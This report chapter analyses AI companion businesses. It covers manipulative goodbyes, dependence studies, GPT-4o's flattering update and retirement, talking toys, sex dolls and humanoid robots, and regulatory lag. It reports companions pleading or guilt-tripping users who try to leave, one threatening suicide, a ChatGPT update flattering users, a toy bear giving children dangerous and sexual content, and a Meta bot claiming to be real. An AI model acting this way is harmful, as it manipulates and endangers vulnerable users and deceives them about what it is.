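Most of the sales pressure in companion apps takes more familiar forms. Rauh and colleagues also searched their recordings of five companion apps for "dark patterns", interface features that benefit the maker at the user's expense. They counted 87 that distorted information, such as vague subscription terms, and 100 that distorted choices. More than half of those that distorted choices presented the options unequally, typically with a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" for declining. Linky put its daily reward of virtual money on the subscription page, so users had to look at the offer to collect it. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advert every time the user opened a chat.

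These counts have no baseline because Rauh and colleagues did not run the same test on a free mobile game or a dating app. Most of the features would be unremarkable in either, and Linky contains slot-machine games. The 187 patterns are better evidence that the industry copied mobile gaming than that it invented a new way to exploit people.

The researchers also marked 171 features that presented the character as a human being, some of which are harder to find in games. About a third implied that it had emotions, desires or other inner states. Replika keeps a diary of what the companion supposedly did and thought while the user was away, and places the animated companion behind its subscription offers. Linky, Paradot and Replika award levels for progress in the relationship. When the researchers wrote that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the companions expressed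 sadness or asked for an explanation. Nomi's reply began "Wait, please don't go!" and went on to describe how much it would miss them. Each of these was a single reply, so they show only that such responses occur in ordinary use.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) looks at what happens over months. It draws on interviews with 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman, who had told Replika that she was deleting it after her exams, said the farewell "made me second-guess everything". Another participant told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A third had to assure her companion every morning that she loved him, and he would not believe her.

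In the worst case, a Character.AI companion told a young woman what not to wear to a party and threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill man in a novel, so the threat may have been faithful role-play. Even so, she said it left her afraid to try an AI relationship again.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that the products are designed to keep their users and call the result "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They have better evidence that these patterns occur than that companies designed the products to produce them. Six of the 16 participants were using general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, which were not sold as partners. Some companions probably became needy because the user and the model wrote a love story together, and neediness is common in love stories. The researchers recruited people partly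 through online forums, so they can't estimate how often these patterns occur. Six of the relationships had ended by the time of the study, which suggests that many users can leave.

### Does attachment keep customers?

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the commercial question. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, 331 of whom were still using the service. People for whom it was more a part of daily life at the start had nearly double the odds of still using it. Neither using it mainly for companionship nor confiding in it made a measurable difference.

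This suggests that habit, rather than attachment, kept customers. But the measure of companionship was crude, recording only whether people named it as their main purpose. Those who did name it used the service more intensively a year later, so companionship may keep customers indirectly by building the habit. Most of the original users also did not answer the second survey, and many of them may have left the service.

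The experiments on how feelings develop point the other way. In their trial of memory, Kirk and colleagues also gave people warmer or colder models. They set the warmth by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations, which let them vary it in even steps, as a drug trial varies the dose. They wanted to know whether liking a companion and wanting it would diverge, as they do in some addictions.

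After the first conversation, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. People with warm models also reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points on average. The sadness grew over the month even as people felt less understood by the model.

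About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues call a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations are also about emotional subjects. These figures come from noisy trends in a few weekly ratings per person. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants knew the chats were about to stop.

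If the pattern is real, customers keep paying for something they enjoy less each month. Companies would also have a reason to limit how warm they make their models, since attachment peaked with moderately warm models and fell with the warmest, which people found off-putting.

Using AI for personal conversations can also increase demand for it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and asked them before and after whom they would choose to talk to about personal matters. The share choosing AI rose from 25% to 32%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82% to 77% (people could choose both). Among those assigned personal topics, the share choosing AI rose from 32% to 43%, but it did not rise among those assigned impersonal topics.

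Shi and colleagues also found that a five-minute conversation was enough to change people's stated choices. They randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, regardless of which they had asked for. Afterwards, 70% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who talked to the stranger. A free trial of a companion may therefore create some of the demand that the company later charges for. But these are survey answers, and people who preferred an AI to a stranger might still prefer a friend to either.

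### Loneliness and well-being

The evidence on whether companion businesses harm their customers is thinner than the public argument suggests. Shi and colleagues analysed conversations from a month-long trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's main results. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or in one of two voices, on subjects that the researchers set or left open. On average, they became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised slightly less with other people.

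In a month-long study by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users with similar starting scores. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chat but not the amount, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study also had no group without AI, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain the overall changes. Dependence was low to begin with, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

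Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent. This suggests that loneliness and dependence don't always rise together, and that talking about one's feelings may not be what makes people dependent.

Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users who stayed heavily engaged had lower well-being a year later, and that this was associated with spending less time with people in person. The associations were small, and the study was observational. For example, people whose friends moved away that year might have had less company, felt worse and turned to Character.AI as a result.

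Other trials favour companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. Over a week of daily use, the relief recurred each day but did not build up. In a six-week trial, students given a wellness companion reported better well-being than students without one. In another trial, however, texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a companion, although the peers had also met briefly in person.

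Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants, for one day in one group and two weeks in the other. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. They also met more people in person, felt better supported, and spent no more or less time working. Two weeks after they got their assistants back, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

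Hardly any of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. Most of them (84%) used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked an assistant. If asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet helps people stay in touch, an assistant that answers the question instead could make its users a little lonelier, even if they feel no attachment to it.

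Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or two weeks, so the result may partly reflect people who expected a break from technology to help reporting that it did. The result is also weaker because about 30% of participants did not answer the last survey. Mood and general well-being did not improve.

The findings conflict less than they appear to, because a conversation with a companion can relieve loneliness for the evening while regular use slightly reduces the time spent with other people. Both effects are small for most people, and none of the trials lasted long enough, or included enough people in serious difficulty, to show what happens to the worst-affected users.

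Attachment and harm therefore need to be measured separately. De Freitas argues that many users are attached to companions in the sense psychologists use for close human relationships, meaning that they want to stay close to the companion, feel distress when it is gone and turn to it for comfort. Some may also draw confidence from it to do other things, though he considers the evidence for that tentative. Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet.

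Grief at losing an AI companion is no more evidence of harm than grief at losing a dog. The attachment becomes a problem if it keeps people from things they would rather be doing, or makes them stay when they want to leave. The student who deleted Replika after her exams got support when she needed it and then moved on, although a farewell made her hesitate.

De Freitas sees the danger in companions that claim to be hurt or lonely. Most attachment is about seeking comfort, but these claims also draw on the user's urge to look after others. Leaving then means giving up a comfort and abandoning something that seems to need help. He would keep constant availability and warmth, but remove pretended distress when the user tries to leave. This is a sensible distinction, partly because testers can check for pretended distress. He predicts that attached users will be more susceptible to these appeals,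 but nobody has yet tested this.

### The case of GPT-4o

General assistants also sell monthly subscriptions, so the same arithmetic applies to them. At $20 a month, cutting monthly cancellations from 5% to 4% raises the expected payments per customer from $400 to $500, regardless of why customers stay. The history of OpenAI's GPT-4o gives evidence both for and against the idea that makers of general assistants gain much from attachment in particular.

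In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and praise plainly bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Tests with small groups of users had gone well, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off.

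Like Chai, OpenAI trained on users' reactions, and it got a result it had not intended. Trusting a measure of what people like in the moment was enough to produce that result, even if no one there wanted attached or flattered customers. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that this measure misleads because a warm model's advantage is greatest in the first conversation. They also rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that warm, relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway to the level that produced the most attachment in their trial. They think training on short-term preferences may have caused the rise.

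GPT-4o's retirement is better evidence on whether companies profit from attachment. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested that they had lost a friend or partner. Within days, the company restored the model for paying subscribers. De Freitas reports an analysis of Reddit posts that found sadness and worse mental health after the change, though the effects were smaller than when Replika removed erotic role-play. In both cases, people who had described the chatbot as a partner were affected most.

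For a few months, then, OpenAI was selling attachment to GPT-4o. In February 2026 it permanently withdrew the model from ChatGPT, despite renewed protests, and said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. If that meant 800,000 people, and all of them paid $20 a month, they brought in about $190 million a year, less than 2% of OpenAI's roughly $13 billion in 2025 revenue. Most of them would probably have kept paying for other parts of ChatGPT. A companion company could hardly have afforded to withdraw a model its users were attached to.

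Heavy attachment also seems rare on ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users, or more than a million people, showed signs of it. The surveys of users showed that far more people use general assistants for company in a looser sense.

General assistants therefore have a real but weaker incentive to encourage emotional attachment. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not judge ChatGPT by time spent but did track whether people came back each day, week and month. That removes the reason to prolong conversations but leaves a reason to make users miss ChatGPT between them. Advertising in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began testing in early 2026, could make time spent matter again.

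### Does restraint pay?

Companies often reply that manipulation is bad business because users will notice, leave and warn others. The last column of the table on goodbyes partly supports this. People who read replies in which the character pleaded or grabbed their arm were much more likely to say they would quit than people who read a neutral goodbye. They were also more likely to say they would complain to others and to think the company deserved a lawsuit. An app that makes its characters plead risks losing a subscriber for less than half a minute of extra use.

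Reputational damage does not discourage the tactic that worked best, hinting that there was one more thing to say. The hint kept people talking longest without raising their intention to quit or complain. People recognised it as manipulative when asked, but it was polite, and they didn't seem to mind. Rudeness damages a company's reputation more reliably than manipulation does, so a company that carefully tested its chatbot's goodbyes would end up using the hint.

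These ratings came from people imagining an app they had never used. Attached customers might be more forgiving, or they might feel more betrayed. Reputational damage can also spread to other companies. The young woman whose companion threatened suicide gave up on AI relationships in general, so Character.AI's competitors lost a potential customer too. When competitors bear part of the loss, each company has too little reason to hold back.

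Companies that also sell other products have more to lose from exploiting emotional attachment. OpenAI, most of whose users wanted an assistant they could trust with facts, took less than a week to withdraw an update that made its model flatter users. A small companion app has less to lose because it can close and reopen under another name. MiniMax, which makes the companion app Talkie, falls somewhere in between. It now gets most of its income from businesses, but it did not yet do so when De Freitas and colleagues found that 57% of Talkie's replies to users' goodbyes were manipulative. If concern for its reputation with business customers restrains a company, Talkie's rate should have fallen since, and repeating the audit would be an easy way to check.

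## Is demand for intimacy driving physical and animated AI bodies?

Companion companies can also try to deepen attachment by giving a character a voice, an animated figure or a physical body. Researchers call this embodiment. An animated figure is software, so a company can send it to another million phones for almost nothing, but workers have to assemble each talking silicone doll, which sells for about the price of a car.

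### Voices and animated figures

xAI added Ani, an anime girl, to its Grok app on 14 July 2025 as a feature of SuperGrok, the subscription version, according to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk adds anime girl companion to Grok AI* (2025). SuperGrok cost $30 a month.

Animated characters like Ani usually add a few ordinary components to a voice conversation. Software matches the character's mouth to the sounds of the reply, and the language model may also pick a gesture, such as a wave, from a library that animators made in advance. The user's phone draws the character as it would draw a video game, so the company pays for little beyond the conversation and the speech. Ani also kept an affection score, which rose when users were attentive and unlocked more suggestive behaviour when it was high enough. Japanese dating games had used affection scores this way since the 1990s.

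xAI's investors paid for the general models behind Ani. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts xAI's revenue at the end of 2025 at about $500 million a year, leaving out advertising on X, and reports that the company raised $20 billion in January 2026. Even if companions had brought in a fifth of that revenue, they would have needed 200 years to match that one round of funding.

A fifth is probably too high. TechCrunch, using Appfigures data, reported that Grok's daily revenue on iPhones roughly quadrupled, from $99,000 to $419,000, when xAI released its Grok 4 model, a few days before it released Ani. On the day the companions launched, downloads rose by about 40% and revenue by about 9%. Ani seems to have attracted curious people more than paying ones, though one day's figures would miss anyone who subscribed after a few weeks of free use.

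To make a video avatar, a neural network takes a picture of a face and a recording of speech and generates every frame of the face speaking. This keeps a graphics processor busy for as long as the avatar is on screen, so it suits a company that needs few minutes of video and has a large budget better than an app whose users chat for hours without paying. Character.AI announced a video avatar model, AvatarFX, in April 2025, but the steady buyers of video avatars are businesses. Synthesia, a British company that sells them mainly for staff training, passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue the same year.

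Demand for animated partners is much older than Ani. In 2016, the Japanese start-up Gatebox began taking orders for a glass cylinder containing a projected anime girl, priced at nearly 300,000 yen (about $2,600). In 2018, a Tokyo man, Akihiko Kondo, held a wedding with the Gatebox version of Hatsune Miku, a virtual pop singer. Gatebox ended that service in 2020, and Kondo could no longer talk to her. Customers like Kondo fit Coopersmith's description of early buyers, but the mass market Coopersmith would predict did not follow.

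Demand for companionship is a good explanation of why Grok has a flirtatious anime girl, and it has probably brought animated characters to market sooner than demand for office software would have. But it explains little about the underlying technology. Games companies had already funded the animation, demand for general assistants funded most of the progress in speech, and corporate customers funded much of the work on video.

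### Companion devices and toys

Most companion devices contain very little AI. They use a microphone and a speaker to connect the user to a language model on a server, so manufacturers can build them from cheap parts and pay for access to the model.

Friend, a $129 pendant that listens to its wearer all day and comments by text message, ran on Google's Gemini. Its founder spent more than $1 million on New York subway ads in 2025. In autumn of that year, Fortune reported that the company had sold about 3,100 pendants for roughly $348,000.

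Toys have done better. MIT Technology Review reported in October 2025 that the Chinese company Haivivi had sold 200,000 units of BubblePal, a talking ball that clips onto a stuffed animal and uses DeepSeek's models. Some public agencies also buy companion robots. New York State's Office for the Aging has given hundreds of older residents ElliQ, a talking robot resembling a desk lamp that starts conversations and reminds people to take their medicine.

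A robot that relies on rented AI can also stop working as a companion while its hardware is intact. The American company Embodied sold a $799 robot called Moxie to help children practise social skills. When the company's funding fell through in December 2024, it told parents that the robots would soon stop working, and some parents had to explain this to their children. Embodied later released software that let owners with technical skills run their own server.

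The best-known safety failure involved Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests in which the bear told researchers where to find knives and how to light matches. In longer conversations it also discussed sexual practices in detail. The toy's restrictions held up fairly well in short exchanges but weakened as the talk went on. A child who likes a toy will talk to it for a long time, so short tests will miss the problem.

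OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models within days, and FoloToy withdrew the bear. FoloToy was selling the bear, Kumma, again before the end of the month, after what it described as a safety review. OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT but had been supplying the model inside a bear meant for them. Mattel, the maker of Barbie, had agreed in June 2025 to work with OpenAI and planned to announce a product that year, but released none. In January 2026 the California state senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year halt to sales of toys with companion chatbots.

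Privacy failures are less sensational and may be more common. Also in January 2026, two security researchers found that anyone with a Google account could log in to the toy company Bondu's web page for parents and staff and read about 50,000 conversations between children and their toys. Bondu quickly fixed the flaw after they reported it.

Toy makers put capable language models from other companies into toys for young children before anyone had properly tested the models in long conversations. In toys, demand for companionship is changing deployment far more than capability. Toys are the only kind of AI body that many households have bought.

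### Sex dolls and humanoid robots

A sex doll with conversational AI is usually an ordinary silicone doll with a motorised head. RealDoll, the best-known American maker, began selling a talking head called Harmony in 2018 that could blink, move its lips and turn its neck. SEXTECHGUIDE's *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (2026) describes the next generation, which can do much the same, so eight years of sales have brought little improvement in the machinery. The head has no cameras yet, though RealDoll is developing them.

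Most of the improvement is in the software. The doll shares its memory with an animated version of the character in a phone app. Sue Ennis, who took over RealDoll in March 2026, told the site that people with a chatbot partner elsewhere could load that personality into the doll. The shared history that keeps people with a chatbot would then help sell hardware. The doll costs about $22,000, as much as 183 years of a $10-a-month companion app subscription. Ennis also said that conversations stay on the owner's device, that the company can see the number of physical interactions, and that some dolls will give lessons in consent.

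The table gives prices and status in late 2026, taken from SEXTECHGUIDE, Thompson's *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000* (2026), and DoNews' *优必选周剑：超仿生机器人订单破万，最低11.98万起* (2026), a Chinese report on the U1 launch. The Lovense figures are from the company's announcement at the CES trade show in January.

| Product | Body | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealDoll Logan | Male doll without AI | $6,999 | Launched December 2026 |
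| RealDoll AI robot | Doll with a moving, talking head | $21,000 to $24,000 | 12 owners testing it |
| Realbotix tabletop humanoids | Torso without arms | Under $12,000 | Pre-order |
| Lovense Emily | Doll with a talking head | $4,000 to $8,000 | Announced for 2027 |
| Somnia Lab Model L | Moving doll that cannot walk | Not settled | Announced for 2027 |
| UBTech U1 Lite and U1 Pro | Half or whole humanoid | 119,800 or 169,800 yuan (about $17,000 or $24,000) | Thousands of orders, few confirmed deliveries |
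| UBTech U1 Ultra | Whole humanoid with more movement | 880,000 or 990,000 yuan (up to about $140,000) | As above |

Logan, RealDoll's newest product, falls short of the publicity about AI bodies. It followed months of interviews about "embodied AI", but SEXTECHGUIDE's *RealDoll's Logan* (2026) points out that it doesn't talk, connect to anything or even vibrate. Somnia Lab is paying actors to wear motion-capture suits so that its robot can copy more than 100 sexual positions. But SEXTECHGUIDE's *Somnia Lab Sex Robot Model L* (2026) found that the cheapest version would come with four positions, that most of the pictures looked computer-generated, and that the pre-order button did not work.

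RealDoll's maker is a subsidiary of Realbotix, which also sells humanoid robots to businesses and now wants to put them in homes. Koetsier (2026), in *Robots*, presents Realbotix as a rival to the firms building robots for chores, because it wants its robots to be friends. Realbotix has said that owners can connect its robots to other companies' language models, including ChatGPT and Meta's Llama, so it can spend its own money on faces and skin and rely on those companies to fund the conversational AI.

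### The U1 and its 13,361 orders

The strongest evidence that demand for intimacy is driving robotics comes from UBTech, a Shenzhen maker of factory robots. On 30 June 2026 it launched the U1, which has silicone skin and a memory of past conversations, and marketed it as a companion that "will love you unconditionally", according to AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026). By then it had taken 13,361 orders. In all of 2025 it sold 1,079 full-size humanoids of all kinds, according to 王's *优必选CEO周剑：超仿生人形机器人订单破万* (2026).

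If every order were for the cheapest model and every buyer paid in full, the U1 would bring in 1.6 billion yuan and make companionship UBTech's largest business. The company's total revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.27 billion yuan, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026).

Those orders are mostly promises to buy, however. The deposit in the June presale was 3,000 yuan, so 13,361 orders would have raised about 40 million yuan, or 13% of what UBTech spent on research in those six months. Deliveries have been slow and hard to confirm. *独家|仿生机器人交付延期？* (杨, 2026) reports that the company's online shop told a reporter on 28 September that no orders had shipped, while head office told the same reporter that deliveries had begun.

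In November UBTech announced its first large order for the U1, 400 units for about 68 million yuan. The buyer, the car dealership chain Yongda, will use them for demonstrations, sales promotion and customer service, according to 金融界's *优必选与永达汽车签约 400台U1 Pro订单金额超6500万元* (2026). The order is therefore not much evidence of demand for intimacy.

中财网's *优必选首获消费级大单 渠道跑通但交付成关键胜负手* (2026), a summary of analysts' notes, puts those 400 units at 20% to 27% of the most UBTech can deliver this year. That implies a limit of about 1,500 to 2,000 units, at most 15% of the June orders. The company is struggling to make enough usable skin and secure custom motors, and its new factory is late.

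The U1 Pro also stands in one place and does no housework, and its battery lasts two to four hours, according to *第一批性爱机器人，满足了谁？* (三伏, 2026). At the launch, people who had seen the promotional film noticed that the real robots moved jerkily.

Still, the U1 has an expressive face with 33 axes of artificial tendon, and its neck has two pivots so that it can tilt like a person's. Factory robots don't need these features, and companies have little reason to develop expressive faces unless they expect customers to look at them. Demand for companions does seem to be helping to pay for this one branch of robotics, along with demand from hotels and showrooms that want a pleasant greeter. Some investors are also funding intimacy products directly. 三伏 describes a Chinese start-up, Mengban, that has raised three rounds of funding to build sex robots.

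### Does a voice or a body deepen attachment?

Companies that sell AI bodies assume that people bond more closely with something they can hear or touch. The evidence for this is mixed, and most of it comes from studies of robots that predate modern language models.

The best recent test is of voice. In the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, people given either a neutral or a more expressive voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, at ordinary levels of use. If voice by itself made people attached, one would expect the opposite. The advantage shrank among the heaviest users, especially those with the neutral voice, though heavy users may have differed in other ways.

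Kiesler, Powers and colleagues (2008) compared a robot with a character on a screen. Each interviewed people about their health, either in the same room or projected life-size from elsewhere. People spent more time with the robot and treated it more like a person, but admitted to fewer bad habits. A body may make people behave as they would in front of a person, which includes hiding things, so a company that wanted intimate disclosures might get more of them through a text interface.

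Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had 239 people talk to an animated interviewer, telling some that a computer was running it and others that a human was. People who believed it was a computer were less afraid to disclose personal information and showed more sadness. Everyone saw the same figure, so the animation cannot explain the difference.

Robots seem to be more persuasive when they are physically present. Li (2015) reviewed 33 experiments and found that people generally responded better to a robot in the room than to the same robot on a screen or to a virtual character. Showing a robot's body on a screen gave little advantage over an animated character, so presence seems to matter more than shape. The effect could apply whether a companion suggests a walk or a paid upgrade.

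Even a soft object without any AI can provide comfort. Moyle and colleagues (2017) gave 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes a furry robot seal called Paro, the same seal switched off, or their usual care. Residents talked to and looked at the working seal more, but the switched-off seal was nearly as effective at reducing agitation.

None of these experiments followed people who chose and paid for a talking partner with a body. A person who has spent $22,000 on a doll has a strong reason to feel the relationship is worth it. Such owners could be much more attached than laboratory volunteers, or could just be more reluctant to admit a mistake.

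### Factories, warehouses and the large laboratories

General robotics gets its funding from sources other than intimacy products. The models behind the current robotics boom are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces them to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google trained a large multimodal language model to generate robot actions directly, so the model could use what it had learned from text and pictures.

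Google has since paired its models with bodies built by the Texas company Apptronik. Sacra's *Google Shadow Robotics Partnership* reports that Google led Apptronik's financing in February 2025 and invested again a year later, and that Amazon backed Agility Robotics for warehouse work. Sacra argues that real-world training time is the scarce asset. A companion robot that stands still and chats records plenty of conversation but almost no object handling, so its data would be of little use to these companies.

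Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model of this kind. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid used it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, picking metal brackets out of bulk bins and placing them in containers in the order the line needed them. One model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

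DeepMind called this a proof of concept and did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the robot worked or how fast, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If 96% refers to single brackets and a container holds 20, the robot would fill only 44% of containers without a mistake (0.96^20). If it refers to whole containers, the result is much more impressive. Either way, a car maker had a robot doing paid work on a real line with a clear standard for success, and no companion robot has been through a comparable test.

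General-purpose language models are also learning to control robots, though they weren't built for it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several models on ten tasks using a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with only its own notes and code from practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart.

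The models did badly at housework. In 90 episodes, they got a total of five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. These are the jobs that would justify a home robot to most buyers. Companion makers sell robots that aren't expected to do housework, which may be why they can take orders from households now while chore robots are still rare.

The laboratories give other reasons for their interest. OpenAI has rebuilt the robotics team it closed some years ago, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised a humanoid demonstration in 2027, according to 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). At Anthropic, the team that looks for dangerous abilities has been testing how well models can operate robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes giving models control of machines ranging from simple simulated toys to a real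 four-legged robot.

Investors have mainly backed robots for industrial use. Chinese robotics companies raised $3.4 billion in venture capital in 2025, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. That is about ten times what people spent on companion apps in the first half of 2026, and only a small part of it can have gone to companion robots.

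Even at UBTech, industrial sales have so far helped pay for companion robots. The company earned 590 million yuan from full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, of which 569 million came from custom systems for industries other than education. Those sales, and shareholders who covered a loss of 339 million yuan, paid for the company that built the U1. Chang (2026), in *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*, likewise describes the U1 as part of a push by technology firms to take robots beyond industrial use.

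Demand for intimacy is therefore not driving physical AI bodies in general. It has more influence on animated ones, where it at least determines what companies release. UBTech could become an exception with the U1. If it delivers most of the 13,361 U1s ordered to homes and their owners keep using them, companion buyers will be financing a large humanoid maker by 2027. If the orders lapse, or turn out to be mostly from showrooms, the U1 will look more like the PlayStation Portable's film discs.

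## Have companion features arrived before the rules meant to govern them?

FoloToy sold parents a talking bear before anyone had properly tested it in long conversations, and much larger companies have also released companion features before such testing. Laws have usually come even later. But for some features, a rule already existed and failed to prevent the harm, and those cases call for a different remedy.

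The table covers six features. The release is when a feature first reached a large audience, and the harm is the earliest widely publicized case, dated by when it happened. A rule counts only if it clearly covered the feature, bound more than one company or person, and took effect after the release. The numbers in brackets are months since the release.

| Feature | First large release | First publicised harm | First company safeguard | First new binding rule |
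|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic role-play | Replika, November 2017 | December 2021: a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle to kill the Queen after his Replika companion encouraged him (49) | February 2023: Replika removed erotic role-play (63) | November 2025: New York's law on AI companions (96) |
| Sexual text | AI Dungeon, a text game, December 2019 | April 2021: players were generating sexual stories about children (16) | April 2021: a content filter (16) | January 2026: California's companion law, for minors only (73) |
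| Sexual images of real people | Face-swapped pornography on Reddit, December 2017 | December 2017: videos using actresses' faces (0) | February 2018: Reddit banned them (2) | July 2019: Virginia made sharing them a crime (19) |
| Animated partners | Ani in Grok, July 2025 | No clear case | No clear case | November 2025: New York's law (4) |
| Cross-session memory | Replika, by October 2017 | April 2025: the death of a 16-year-old, which his parents' lawsuit blames partly on ChatGPT's memory (90) | By February 2024: ChatGPT users could delete its notes (76) | May 2018: the EU's data protection regulation (7) |
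| Open-ended chat with minors | Character.AI, September 2022 | February 2024: the death of a 14-year-old user (17) | October 2024: new limits for minors (25) | January 2026: California's companion law (40) |

The median lag between a release and a rule is about two and a half years, but it depends heavily on the starting dates. The lag for romantic role-play is 96 months counted from Replika in 2017, but 38 months counted from Character.AI in 2022, which drew a much larger audience than Replika had in 2017. Counting animated partners from Gatebox's projected anime girl in 2016 would raise their lag from four months to nearly nine years.

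The two shortest lags come from laws that legislators did not write with these features in mind. The European Union's 2016 data protection regulation covers all kinds of personal data, so it applied to the notes a companion keeps about a user as soon as it took effect. New York passed its companion law in May 2025, two months before xAI released Ani. That law covers software that simulates a continuing relationship, regardless of its appearance.

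Regulators can also use existing law to act against a single company before rules specific to companion products take effect. Italy's data protection authority used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to act against Replika in February 2023, 33 months before New York's law on AI companions took effect.

Companies mostly introduced safeguards after a harm was publicised, with a lag of 14 months for romantic role-play and eight months for chat with minors. The table records when each safeguard was introduced, whether or not it worked, so the lag before users had effective protection is longer.

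### Meta's rules on romantic chat with children

Meta had written rules for its chatbots, but they permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) revealed the rules, an internal document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It gave "every inch of you is a masterpiece" as an example of an acceptable reply to a shirtless eight-year-old, though it forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

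Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, so it is hard to blame the examples on one careless employee, though reviewers could have missed a few lines in 200 pages. *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), reprinted in Dawn, also describes passages that let chatbots produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

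Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. It called the examples errors and admitted that it had enforced its policies inconsistently. It kept the rules allowing romantic role-play with adults. On the same day, Reuters reported that a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive impairments had died after falling while hurrying to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had told him she was real and given him an address.

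Two weeks later, Meta announced what a spokesperson called "interim changes". It would train its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers. It also limited teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity, which blocked access to personas such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", according to The Decoder (2025). In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

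Senator Edward Markey wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in September 2023 to warn him about the company's chatbots, according to a letter Markey's office published after the Reuters report. Meta changed its rules on children 23 months later, within days of a reporter's questions.

The episode also raised the unsettled question of whether the American law that has protected platforms from most liability for users' posts since 1996 extends to a chatbot's own words. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that a platform letting a user post troubling material is different from the platform producing it. Meta was therefore writing its standards with little guidance about what it might be liable for.

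### xAI's companions and the Grok images

xAI sold Grok as the assistant that refused less. From the beginning, it advertised that Grok would answer "spicy" questions that most other AI systems rejected. It released Ani in July 2025 and a video generator with a "spicy" setting in August. In December 2025 it gave every user tools to generate and edit images, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

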